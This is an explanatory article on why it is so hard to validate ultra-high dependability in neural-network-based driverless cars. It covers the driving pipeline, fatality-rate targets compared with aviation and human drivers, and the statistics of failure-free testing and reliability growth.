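# Why validating ultra-high dependability for neural-network-based autonomous vehicles is so hard

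## What it means to validate a driverless car

A driverless car is driven entirely by a computer system, with nobody on board ready to take over. Validating such a car means gaining justified confidence that it will meet its safety goal in real traffic. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs them in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company reports having driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to the state regulator's figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved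 the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which include a shared method for validating the vehicles (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News, 2026).

Validating a driverless car is hard because human drivers kill someone so rarely per mile that the car could run for years without a fatal crash and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### From the kerb to the brakes

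Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 25 mph along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb from between two parked vans. The taxi covers about 11 metres every second, so its computer may have only a second or two to respond. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) divides the classical approach to this task into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The car repeats this sequence continuously as it drives.

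A driverless car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colours and shapes, lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and radar measures speeds and works through rain and fog. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. The sensing is done by hardware and conventional software, meaning programs whose instructions engineers wrote themselves. Other software compares the readings with a stored map to work out where the car is.

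At this point the pedestrian is a patch of pixels and perhaps a small cluster of laser returns. Perception turns such data into the local model, a description of nearby road users, objects and road layout that planning relies on. In current cars, neural networks do most of the perception. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also includes the inferred intentions of other people on the road in the local model. In early systems, programmers chose what the local model would record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. The network described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) still outputs recognisable objects, but it also produces embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning no programmer chose.

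Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds, since she may walk on, freeze or jump back. Planning then chooses the taxi's path and speed, for example to brake hard in its lane. Engineers once wrote much of this as rules, which neural networks have largely replaced. In Waymo's design, one network both predicts what other road users will do and generates the taxi's path. A separate layer, which also uses AI, checks the path against physical limits and traffic law. The last stage, control, converts the path into steering and braking commands, usually with conventional software.

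Tesla went further in 2024, when version 12 of its driving software replaced the whole chain from camera image to steering and braking with a single neural network, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount. Perception, prediction and planning still have to happen, but they happen inside that network, with no fixed boundary between them where an engineer could inspect the result. Other makers keep more structure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a reference design in which a main channel built on machine learning proposes what to do, a checker can reject the proposal, and a fallback brings the car to a state of acceptably low risk.

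### What a neural network is

A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula, arranged in layers of simple units. In a common version each unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer receives pixel brightnesses or laser distances. The last layer might output a score between 0 and 1 for "there is a pedestrian here".

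The weights start at arbitrary values, and training adjusts them. A training program feeds the network an image in which someone has marked a pedestrian, and the network outputs, say, 0.2 where the right answer is 1. The program then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

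Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training a network to drive. In the first, the program adjusts the network's weights until its steering and braking match recordings of people driving. The network then drives well in ordinary situations but remains weak in rare ones, because the recordings contain few or no examples of them. The second phase, reinforcement learning, scores the results of the network's own driving, much of it in simulation, and rewards wider safety margins. When several networks work in a chain, the corrections can pass back through all of them. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the quality of the final driving decision in Waymo's cars therefore shapes which details of an object the perception network keeps.

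A neural network learns to recognize pedestrians from training examples, not from a written description, and whatever it learns is spread over millions or even billions of weights. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the hope that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, but they know of no strong method that guarantees this.

### The vocabulary of dependability

A fatal crash in Arizona illustrates the basic terms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to the timeline reproduced by Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar, it then classified her as "other", as a vehicle, alternately as each, as a bicycle, as unknown, and, with 1.2 seconds left, as a bicycle again. The software that combined the sensor data kept switching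 between sensors, so the car never predicted her path, although its sensors had detected her in some form for several seconds.

A *fault* is a defect in a system, and the scheme for combining the sensors was one. A *failure* is the system's departure from its required behaviour, which happened when the car drove into someone. A fault can be present in a car for years before a situation arises in which it causes a failure.

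The required behaviour may also go beyond the written specification. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, so a car can meet its specification and still fail. It can also fail when every component meets its own specification, because the components interact in a way the designers did not foresee.

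*Dependability* covers reliability, safety and related properties. Avizienis and colleagues define it as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", so a system is dependable only if trust in it can be justified.

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a design or program meets its written specification, from *validation*, which means gaining justified confidence that the system meets its dependability goal in real use. Suppose the specification requires the planner to start braking within 0.2 seconds whenever the local model contains a pedestrian whose predicted path crosses the taxi's. An engineer can verify conventional planning code against that requirement, in principle with perfect accuracy. Validation has to establish whether 0.2 seconds is quick enough and whether the pedestrian gets into the local model at all. Even verification is a problem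 for the perception network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that networks of this size have no formal specification, and that nobody has managed to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

Anyone who claims a driverless car is safe must also state the conditions under which the claim holds. The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft UN rules emphasize defining this domain. Waymo began its service in Austin, Texas, inside a fixed area and widened that area as operating data came in. Evidence that a driverless taxi stops for pedestrians on dry, mapped streets does not show that it will stop for them in snow.

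### Building a safe car, having one, and showing it

On 23 January 2026, something close to the imagined event happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A child came out from behind a tall SUV, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (Axios, 2026) reports Waymo's statements that the car performed exactly as planned and that, in the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation, noting that children were arriving for school and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

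The hard braking is some evidence that Waymo's engineers did good work on *building* a safe car. Whether the company *has* a safe car depends on how often its cars will hit people over all the streets and pedestrians they will ever meet, whether or not anyone knows that rate. One incident reveals very little about it. *Showing* that the car is safe takes evidence that would convince a sceptical outsider. Here, the comparison with a human driver rests on the company's own model, and no braking record can establish whether 17 mph was a suitable speed beside a school at that hour.

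Suppose two driverless taxis both stop for a pedestrian between two vans. One will fail to detect one pedestrian in a billion, and the other will fail to detect one in ten million, always someone carrying a large box. After months of driving, the two taxis would very probably have identical records, and their design teams may have worked with equal care.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, puts invented numbers on the gap between having and showing. Let 90% of newly certified airliner models be as safe as claimed, with at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, and let the other 10% turn out far worse, at 10⁻². Passengers who board a new model and know nothing more about it accept a risk of up to

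0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in a thousand, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nine models in ten are every bit as safe as their makers claimed. The trouble is that nobody can yet tell which nine, and the small chance of a bad one makes up nearly all of the risk. Long operation without surprises would rightly bring the figure down.

### Littlewood and Strigini's thesis

Strigini had been working on this problem for 35 years. In 1990 he and Bev Littlewood, both at the Centre for Software Reliability in London, submitted a paper to the Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, which published it in 1993 as "Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems". They were responding to a requirement that certain aircraft equipment have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. They held that engineers sometimes cannot meet such requirements and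 that, more often, nobody can show that a system meets them. *Ultra-high dependability* here means a required failure rate so low that no feasible amount of testing could, by itself, show that a system meets it.

Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the kinds of evidence a developer can use to show that a system is dependable. The developer can show that failures become rarer as the team removes faults, run long tests on the finished system, calculate the reliability that duplicated components should provide, or cite good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence could support claims only up to a certain level of dependability. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of what some real applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude.

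In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their original paper after twenty years. They stand by its basic message but deny that it fixed a numerical ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as readers often thought. The limit, they write, depends on the particular system, the evidence that can be collected about it, and what the field knows about similar systems. It applies to the claimed bound on failures together with the confidence in that claim. When a requirement exceeds this limit, society can keep the system out of use, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a looser requirement at first, which is a political decision about acceptable risk.

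### The argument about cars

Strigini now uses an automated car as an example of a system that requires ultra-high dependability. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the longer argument that applies when the car depends on neural networks.

The public will probably expect driverless cars to kill far less often than human drivers do, which pushes the tolerable rate of fatal failures towards that of airliners. Testing alone cannot show a rate that low, because it would take far more failure-free driving than any maker could do before putting the car into service. Aircraft makers face the same problem and address it by understanding the design. They identify the hazards, write requirements that deal with them, and give reasons why the finished system must meet those requirements. This gives them confidence before the system enters service that it has few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing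 can then support a much stronger claim than it could alone.

Neural networks are hard to validate by inspection. Training finds the weights by experiment, and an engineer who inspects them cannot say why the network labels one patch of pixels a pedestrian and another a shadow, let alone why it will label the next million pedestrians correctly. This is the most disputed step in the argument. Other researchers hold that careful training, analysis and testing can justify claims about the network itself.

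An engineer who accepts the step will want to surround the network with software that people understand. A *guard* is a component that checks another component's output while the car drives and can overrule it. If the guard takes the pedestrian's position from the local model, it will miss any pedestrian the perception network missed. A guard with its own simple sensor, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, avoids that dependence, but it tends to act late and harshly, covers only some hazards, and may cause a rear-end collision. Both designs add parts that can fail, so the maker must also produce evidence for the guard, the manoeuvre it triggers, and the way the two work with the rest of the car. The argument's conclusion is that a driverless car might be as safe as its makers intend, but they would still be unable to show this, at the level the target requires, before the car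 goes into service.

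## How rare failures must be

Whether driverless cars need ultra-high dependability, meaning a level too strict for testing alone to confirm, depends on the safety target people set for them. Proposed targets differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest one fatal event in ten billion miles as a likely target, about a hundred times better than human drivers. Other researchers would allow driverless cars on the road as soon as they are slightly safer than the average driver.

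### The aviation figure

Engineers often compare these targets with a figure from aviation, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the US, requires any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), this means nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. The upper end is 1.5 billion hours, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

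The number itself is older and came from a rougher calculation. As the FAA recounts, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. They therefore wanted the systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could bring it down, and gave each an equal share:

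10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition separately, and all of them together may reach 10⁻⁷. The total rate at which a car kills people is therefore better compared with 10⁻⁷.

Aviation's failure categories also don't fit road crashes well. The FAA calls a failure "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A failure that would kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the crew is "hazardous", and each such failure may occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most fatal road crashes kill one person, so they would usually count as hazardous, the class with the more lenient limit.

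The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. It allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and it says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. A manufacturer that calculates a figure below 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure still has not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### How often human drivers kill

The literature on driverless cars usually gives the American human-driver rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from a 2016 study by RAND, a US research institute, which used the 32,719 road deaths of 2013 and the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. A later table in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities for the First Half* of 2025 gives 1.10 for 2013.

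The latest full-year rate, for 2025, is also 1.10. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts that year's deaths at 36,640. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an early estimate of 1.02. The rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so the right comparison is with 1.05, the rate for the first half of 2025.

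Even this benchmark depends on which deaths are counted. For the same six months of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports a rate of 1.12. The council, a non-profit organisation, counts deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts them only up to 30 days. NHTSA's rate also rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, and in 2025 it ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. "As safe as a human driver" can therefore mean targets that differ by a factor of three. All these rates include the deaths that drunk and exhausted drivers cause, as well as some that no driver could have prevented.

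### From miles to hours

Road deaths are usually given per mile and aviation failures per hour. Multiplying the rate per mile by the speed in miles per hour converts one to the other. At 30 mph, the human rate is

1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about one death in three million hours of driving. The table starts from this rate. Its last column applies each target to the 3.32 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2025.

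| Target | Deaths per mile | Miles per death | Deaths per hour at 30 mph | US deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 91 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 36,600 |
| 10 times better | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 910 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,660 |
| 100 times better | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.1 billion | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 366 |
| 1,000 times better | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 91 billion | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 37 |

Bloomfield and Rushby start with a target of one death per billion miles and convert it to around 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph. The exact result is 3 × 10⁻⁸, so their rounding loosens the target by a factor of more than three. The original target is eleven times better than human drivers, but the rounded one is only about three times better.

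The slip does little harm to their argument, because they later say the real target might be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. That, they say, would bring cars within or beyond the range of requirements for commercial aircraft. In the table, these two targets fall on either side of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The comparison still makes aviation's requirements look stricter than they are, because 10⁻⁹ applies to only one failure condition. A car ten times better than human drivers would beat the 10⁻⁷ that British regulators allowed for all of Concorde's systems together.

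But there are so many cars that the same hourly rate would lead to many more deaths. At an average of 30 mph, Americans drive about 110 billion hours a year, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean about 110 deaths a year. If a maker sells a million cars of one type and each covers 150,000 miles, expecting less than one death over the cars' lifetime, as the FAA's wording would require, means a rate below 7 × 10⁻¹² per mile, more than 1,600 times lower than that of human drivers.

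A maker would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving without a death to show that its car meets even the first target in the table, which is to match human drivers. A target ten times stricter multiplies that distance by ten. Judged by the distance required, all four targets are ultra-high for a car that has not yet entered service.

### Which failures to count

The problem looks much easier if the target covers crashes of any kind. The next table uses 2024 counts from NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, except in the first row, which includes the National Safety Council's estimate of crashes not reported to the police.

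| Event | US total, 2024 | Per 100 million miles | Per hour at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 13.1 million | about 400 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Police-reported crash | 6.18 million | 188 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Person injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Person killed | 39,254 | 1.19 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. A car that crashed a tenth as often would have one about every five million miles, and a moderately large fleet could confirm that rate within months. A target for serious injuries would fall between the last two rows, depending on which injuries count as serious.

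Driverless cars' crash rates are an unreliable guide to their death rates, because their ratio of crashes to deaths may differ from that of human drivers, who had 157 police-reported crashes for every death in 2024. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the minor bumps that people have in car parks and still, very occasionally, drive at full speed into someone it failed to detect.

The death rate also differs from the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes. According to NHTSA figures reproduced by the National Safety Council, the 39,254 deaths in 2024 happened in 36,297 crashes involving 55,620 vehicles. That is 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven. A robotaxi company that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault, should compare its rate with 1.69. Comparing it with the death rate of 1.19 would make its cars look worse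 than they are.

Engineers can also state a failure rate per demand, meaning per occasion when the system has to act. If each demand is a five-mile taxi ride, human drivers' rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile becomes one death in 18 million rides. Waymo would take about a year to give that many rides in California at its September 2026 pace.

The demand could also be an emergency. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles a car meets a situation that will kill someone unless it reacts correctly, and that all deaths arise in this way. To match human drivers, it may then fail in about one emergency in 900:

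1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile ÷ 10⁻⁵ emergencies per mile = 1.1 × 10⁻³ per emergency

A test track could stage thousands of emergencies to check the one-in-900 requirement, but the calculation works only if the engineers know how often each kind of emergency occurs and have staged the right ones.

### How safe is safe enough

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote a RAND report on the question, favours deploying driverless cars early because human drivers will go on killing people while everyone waits for a better machine. She says in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that putting the cars on the road when they are "just better than average saves a lot of lives", perhaps as many as half a million. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames part of the delay on drivers' belief that they are better than average.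 Drivers who believe this will see little benefit in a car that is only better than average.

Littlewood and Strigini accept a similar argument for robotic surgery. A moderately dependable machine can still reduce harm if the human it replaces often fails. Suppose that surgeons lose one patient in 20 during a difficult operation and that a robot would lose one in 100. The robot would save four more patients in every hundred. A trial of ordinary size could show that it was better, so nobody would need to prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

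Human drivers also kill about 100 people a day in the US. If cars only a tenth safer had done all the driving in 2025, about 3,700 fewer people would have died. This is a good reason to want such cars, and insisting on a car 1,000 times safer could lead to many more deaths. But cars that are only a little safer would still be hard to validate. The surgeons in the example lose a patient every 20 operations, whereas human drivers cause a death every 91 million miles, so a car slightly safer or more dangerous than a human driver will go a very long way before anyone can tell which it is. Keeping the fleet small limits the harm in the meantime. A car twice as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to cause about one extra death in its first 100 million miles. If it did all the driving in the country, it would cause more than 36,000 extra deaths a year.

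Others expect the public to reject a car that is only slightly better. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, as saying that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby base their factor of 100 or 1,000 on his remarks.

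There is little evidence that the public would be this strict. Diess was making a forecast. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, but they add that the company's poor initial response probably contributed to that. Passengers in California take more than a million driverless rides a month without proof of anything like a hundredfold improvement. But pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without having chosen it, so ridership is a poor guide to what they would accept.

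In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) argues that governments should hold driverless cars to aviation's safety standard, whatever the public currently tolerates. Almost no passengers die on commercial flights each year, while about 40,000 people die on American roads. Conner attributes the difference to what political leaders decide is "safe enough" and denies that driving is inherently riskier. That denial goes too far, because cars share their routes with children and cyclists, but Conner is right that choosing a safety target is a political decision.

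All these positions express safety as an average, and Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that an average can hide new harms. If driverless cars changed a city's annual road deaths from 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians to 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians, total deaths would halve, but more pedestrians would die. Koopman also argues that a good average does not excuse a blameworthy error. Thirty years of safe driving would not lead a court to acquit a driver who ran a red light and killed someone.

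Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, separate the average risk to society from the risk in a single situation, such as passing a school, and hold that a maker has to consider both. A car can meet any target in the first table and still pose an unacceptable risk when passing a school.

Regulators generally ask for the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also how the car industry's international standards define safety. A carmaker has to turn that phrase into a number. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken. An automatic emergency brake may sometimes stop the car for no reason, and the car behind may run into it. In the example, this risk is acceptable if false braking is no more frequent than the rear-end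 collisions that human drivers cause. The carmaker calculates the average distance between these collisions by dividing the miles that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. It can then add a safety margin.

The standard permits several tests for justifying a risk, and the same car can pass one and fail another. One test is a positive risk balance, meaning the car prevents more harm than it causes. Another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably possible. A car slightly safer than human drivers would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if its maker had left out an affordable sensor that would have saved more lives.

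## What failure-free driving can prove

If a fleet of driverless cars drives millions of miles and nobody dies, that is some evidence that the cars are safe. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how far the cars drove, and a short calculation gives the distance needed.

### Three divided by the target

Let p be the probability that a car kills someone in any one mile. Assume that p is the same for every mile, and that a death in one mile makes a death in another neither more nor less likely. The car then completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − p, two miles with probability (1 − p)², and n miles with probability

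(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Now set p to the highest death rate the target allows. The maker wants a test so long that a car at this limit would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

A more dangerous car would have even less chance of passing. A death-free test of this length therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the car's death rate is below p. For the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, n is 275 million miles, a figure that *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made well known. The table applies the formula to stricter targets and other confidence levels.

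| Confidence | Distance | Match human drivers | 10 times better | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 ÷ p | 64 million miles | 640 million | 6.4 billion |
| 95% | 3.0 ÷ p | 275 million miles | 2.75 billion | 27.5 billion |
| 99% | 4.6 ÷ p | 422 million miles | 4.2 billion | 42 billion |

Choosing a lower confidence level shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At that level, a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass half the time. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard ISO 21448 applies the same formula to automatic emergency brakes, uses 67% in its example and sets no minimum.

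A test that allows no deaths also fails many good cars. Over 275 million miles, a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of causing no deaths, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The maker can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test. Driving 435 million miles with at most one death, or 578 million with at most two, gives the same 95% confidence.

But the maker has to choose before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles with no deaths, but one occurs and it extends the test to 435 million. The second chance raises the probability that a car as dangerous as human drivers will pass from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore hold that engineers must start a new test after a failure. They also examine sequential tests, which let engineers check the result as they go and continue after a failure. These tests avoid restarts but hardly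 shorten the minimum distance. At 99% confidence, a sequential test could pass a car sooner than the simple rule only if it wrongly failed more than about 92% of the cars that met its stricter goal.

### What the confidence refers to

In classical statistics, 95% confidence means that a car that misses its target would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of meeting its target, and Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two meanings radical. If 100 makers all entered cars exactly at the limit, about five cars would pass, and those five would be no safer than the other 95.

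The Bayesian approach gives a probability about the car, but the assessor must first state how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. Someone who knows nothing else might treat all rates as equally probable. After t miles without a failure, the probability density for a rate λ is then te^(−λt), and the probability that the rate is below p is 1 − e^(−pt). If p is the human drivers' rate, this is again 95% at 275 million miles, but here it is the probability that the car matches human drivers.

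The same starting point gives the chance that the car will drive another s miles without a failure. It is the chance of surviving s miles at each possible rate, averaged over all the rates:

∫ te^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t ÷ (t + s)

Littlewood and Strigini's central point is that a system that has run for t hours without failing, and about which nothing else is known, has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For a 95% chance, the past run must be 19 times as long as the future one. A million cars that each cover 150,000 miles will drive 150 billion miles in total. To have even odds that none of them ever kills anyone, the maker would first need to drive 150 billion miles without a death.

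A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable, is only one way to represent ignorance. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to rates near zero. With the Jeffreys prior, 176 million death-free miles are enough for 95% confidence, about a third fewer than with the uniform prior, even though nobody has learned anything more about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until the field agrees on a better method. An assessor with evidence about the design could justify a more favourable prior and so a shorter test.

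### The RAND study's three questions

The figure of 275 million miles is the answer to the easiest of three questions Kalra and Paddock ask. The other two are how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

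| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, a rate no worse than human drivers' | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

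Measuring a rate takes longer because the maker has to wait for failures to happen. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 ÷ √x of the count. The margin falls to 20% at 96 deaths, and a car with the same death rate as human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

For the third question, let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the car's lower rate. The distance is

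n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + z) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The value of z depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that a car that really is 20% better than human drivers will pass. The required distance is 5 billion miles at 50% power (z = 0) and 11 billion at 80% power (z = 0.842). People quote both distances as RAND's answer, and both appear in Kalra and Paddock's original report, *Driving to Safety*, and in the later journal article. The larger one is the better guide, since few makers would run a test for centuries if a car that was 20% better had an even chance of failing it. At 80% power, a car only 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

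The formula is inaccurate for cars that are much better than human drivers, because it relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than 30 failures. For a car 90% better, it gives about 70 million miles, a quarter of the distance needed even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives 435 million miles with one death allowed, and such a car would have a 92% chance of passing that test. This distance is still long, but far less than 11 billion miles. The study's largest figures apply to cars that are only slightly better than human drivers.

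In another respect the study is too generous, because it treats the human rate as known exactly. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the rule of three to New York's taxis, which drove 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone. That is one per 134 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 401 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate was no higher. But because seven is a small count, the taxis' long-run figure could plausibly be between 65 million and 335 million miles per crash, and the required test distance would change with it. The national benchmark also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might not match them at the end.

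A larger fleet would finish the test sooner, and Waymo alone now reports more than 200 million miles. But a company builds a fleet of that size by putting the cars into service, and the test was meant to help decide whether to do that.

Testing the crash rate takes fewer miles than testing the death rate, as the crash column shows. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggested that crashes might be the better measure, since driverless cars will keep the seat belts and airbags that stop crashes from becoming fatal. Bishop read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year. Such a test would identify a car that crashes too often, but a low crash rate is an unreliable guide to the death rate, and seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians.

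### Why fixing faults does not escape the limit

When a car fails during testing, engineers look for the fault and fix it, so the car should become safer as the miles add up. Perhaps a maker could measure this improvement and extrapolate it to the target, without driving billions of miles in the final version. Software engineers have tried this for decades with *reliability growth models*, which use the times between past failures to predict the time to the next one.

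Littlewood and Strigini examined the failure record of a program whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the program had run for about 6,400 seconds, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was about 290 seconds. After 130 failures, it had run for about 74,000 seconds, but the estimate had risen to only about 1,050 seconds. Each second of estimated mean time to failure had taken about 22 seconds of running by the 40th failure and about 70 by the 130th.

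Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show themselves first. Suppose a fault causes a fatal failure at a rate r per mile, and engineers remove it perfectly the first time it does so. The chance that it is still in the car after t miles is e^(−rt), so the death rate to expect from it is

r × e^(−rt)

A fault with a high failure rate r has almost certainly been found and repaired after t miles, while one with a very low r does little harm. The worst case is in between, at r = 1 ÷ t, where the expected rate is 0.37 ÷ t, so doubling the miles only halves it. After 275 million miles in which every fault found was repaired perfectly, one such fault would still contribute 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, and nine of them would make the car more dangerous than a human driver.

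Software can contain many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of execution, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If every such failure killed someone, a single fault of this kind would cause deaths at about seven times the rate allowed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Yet removing it would barely change the failure rate of a system with hundreds more like it.

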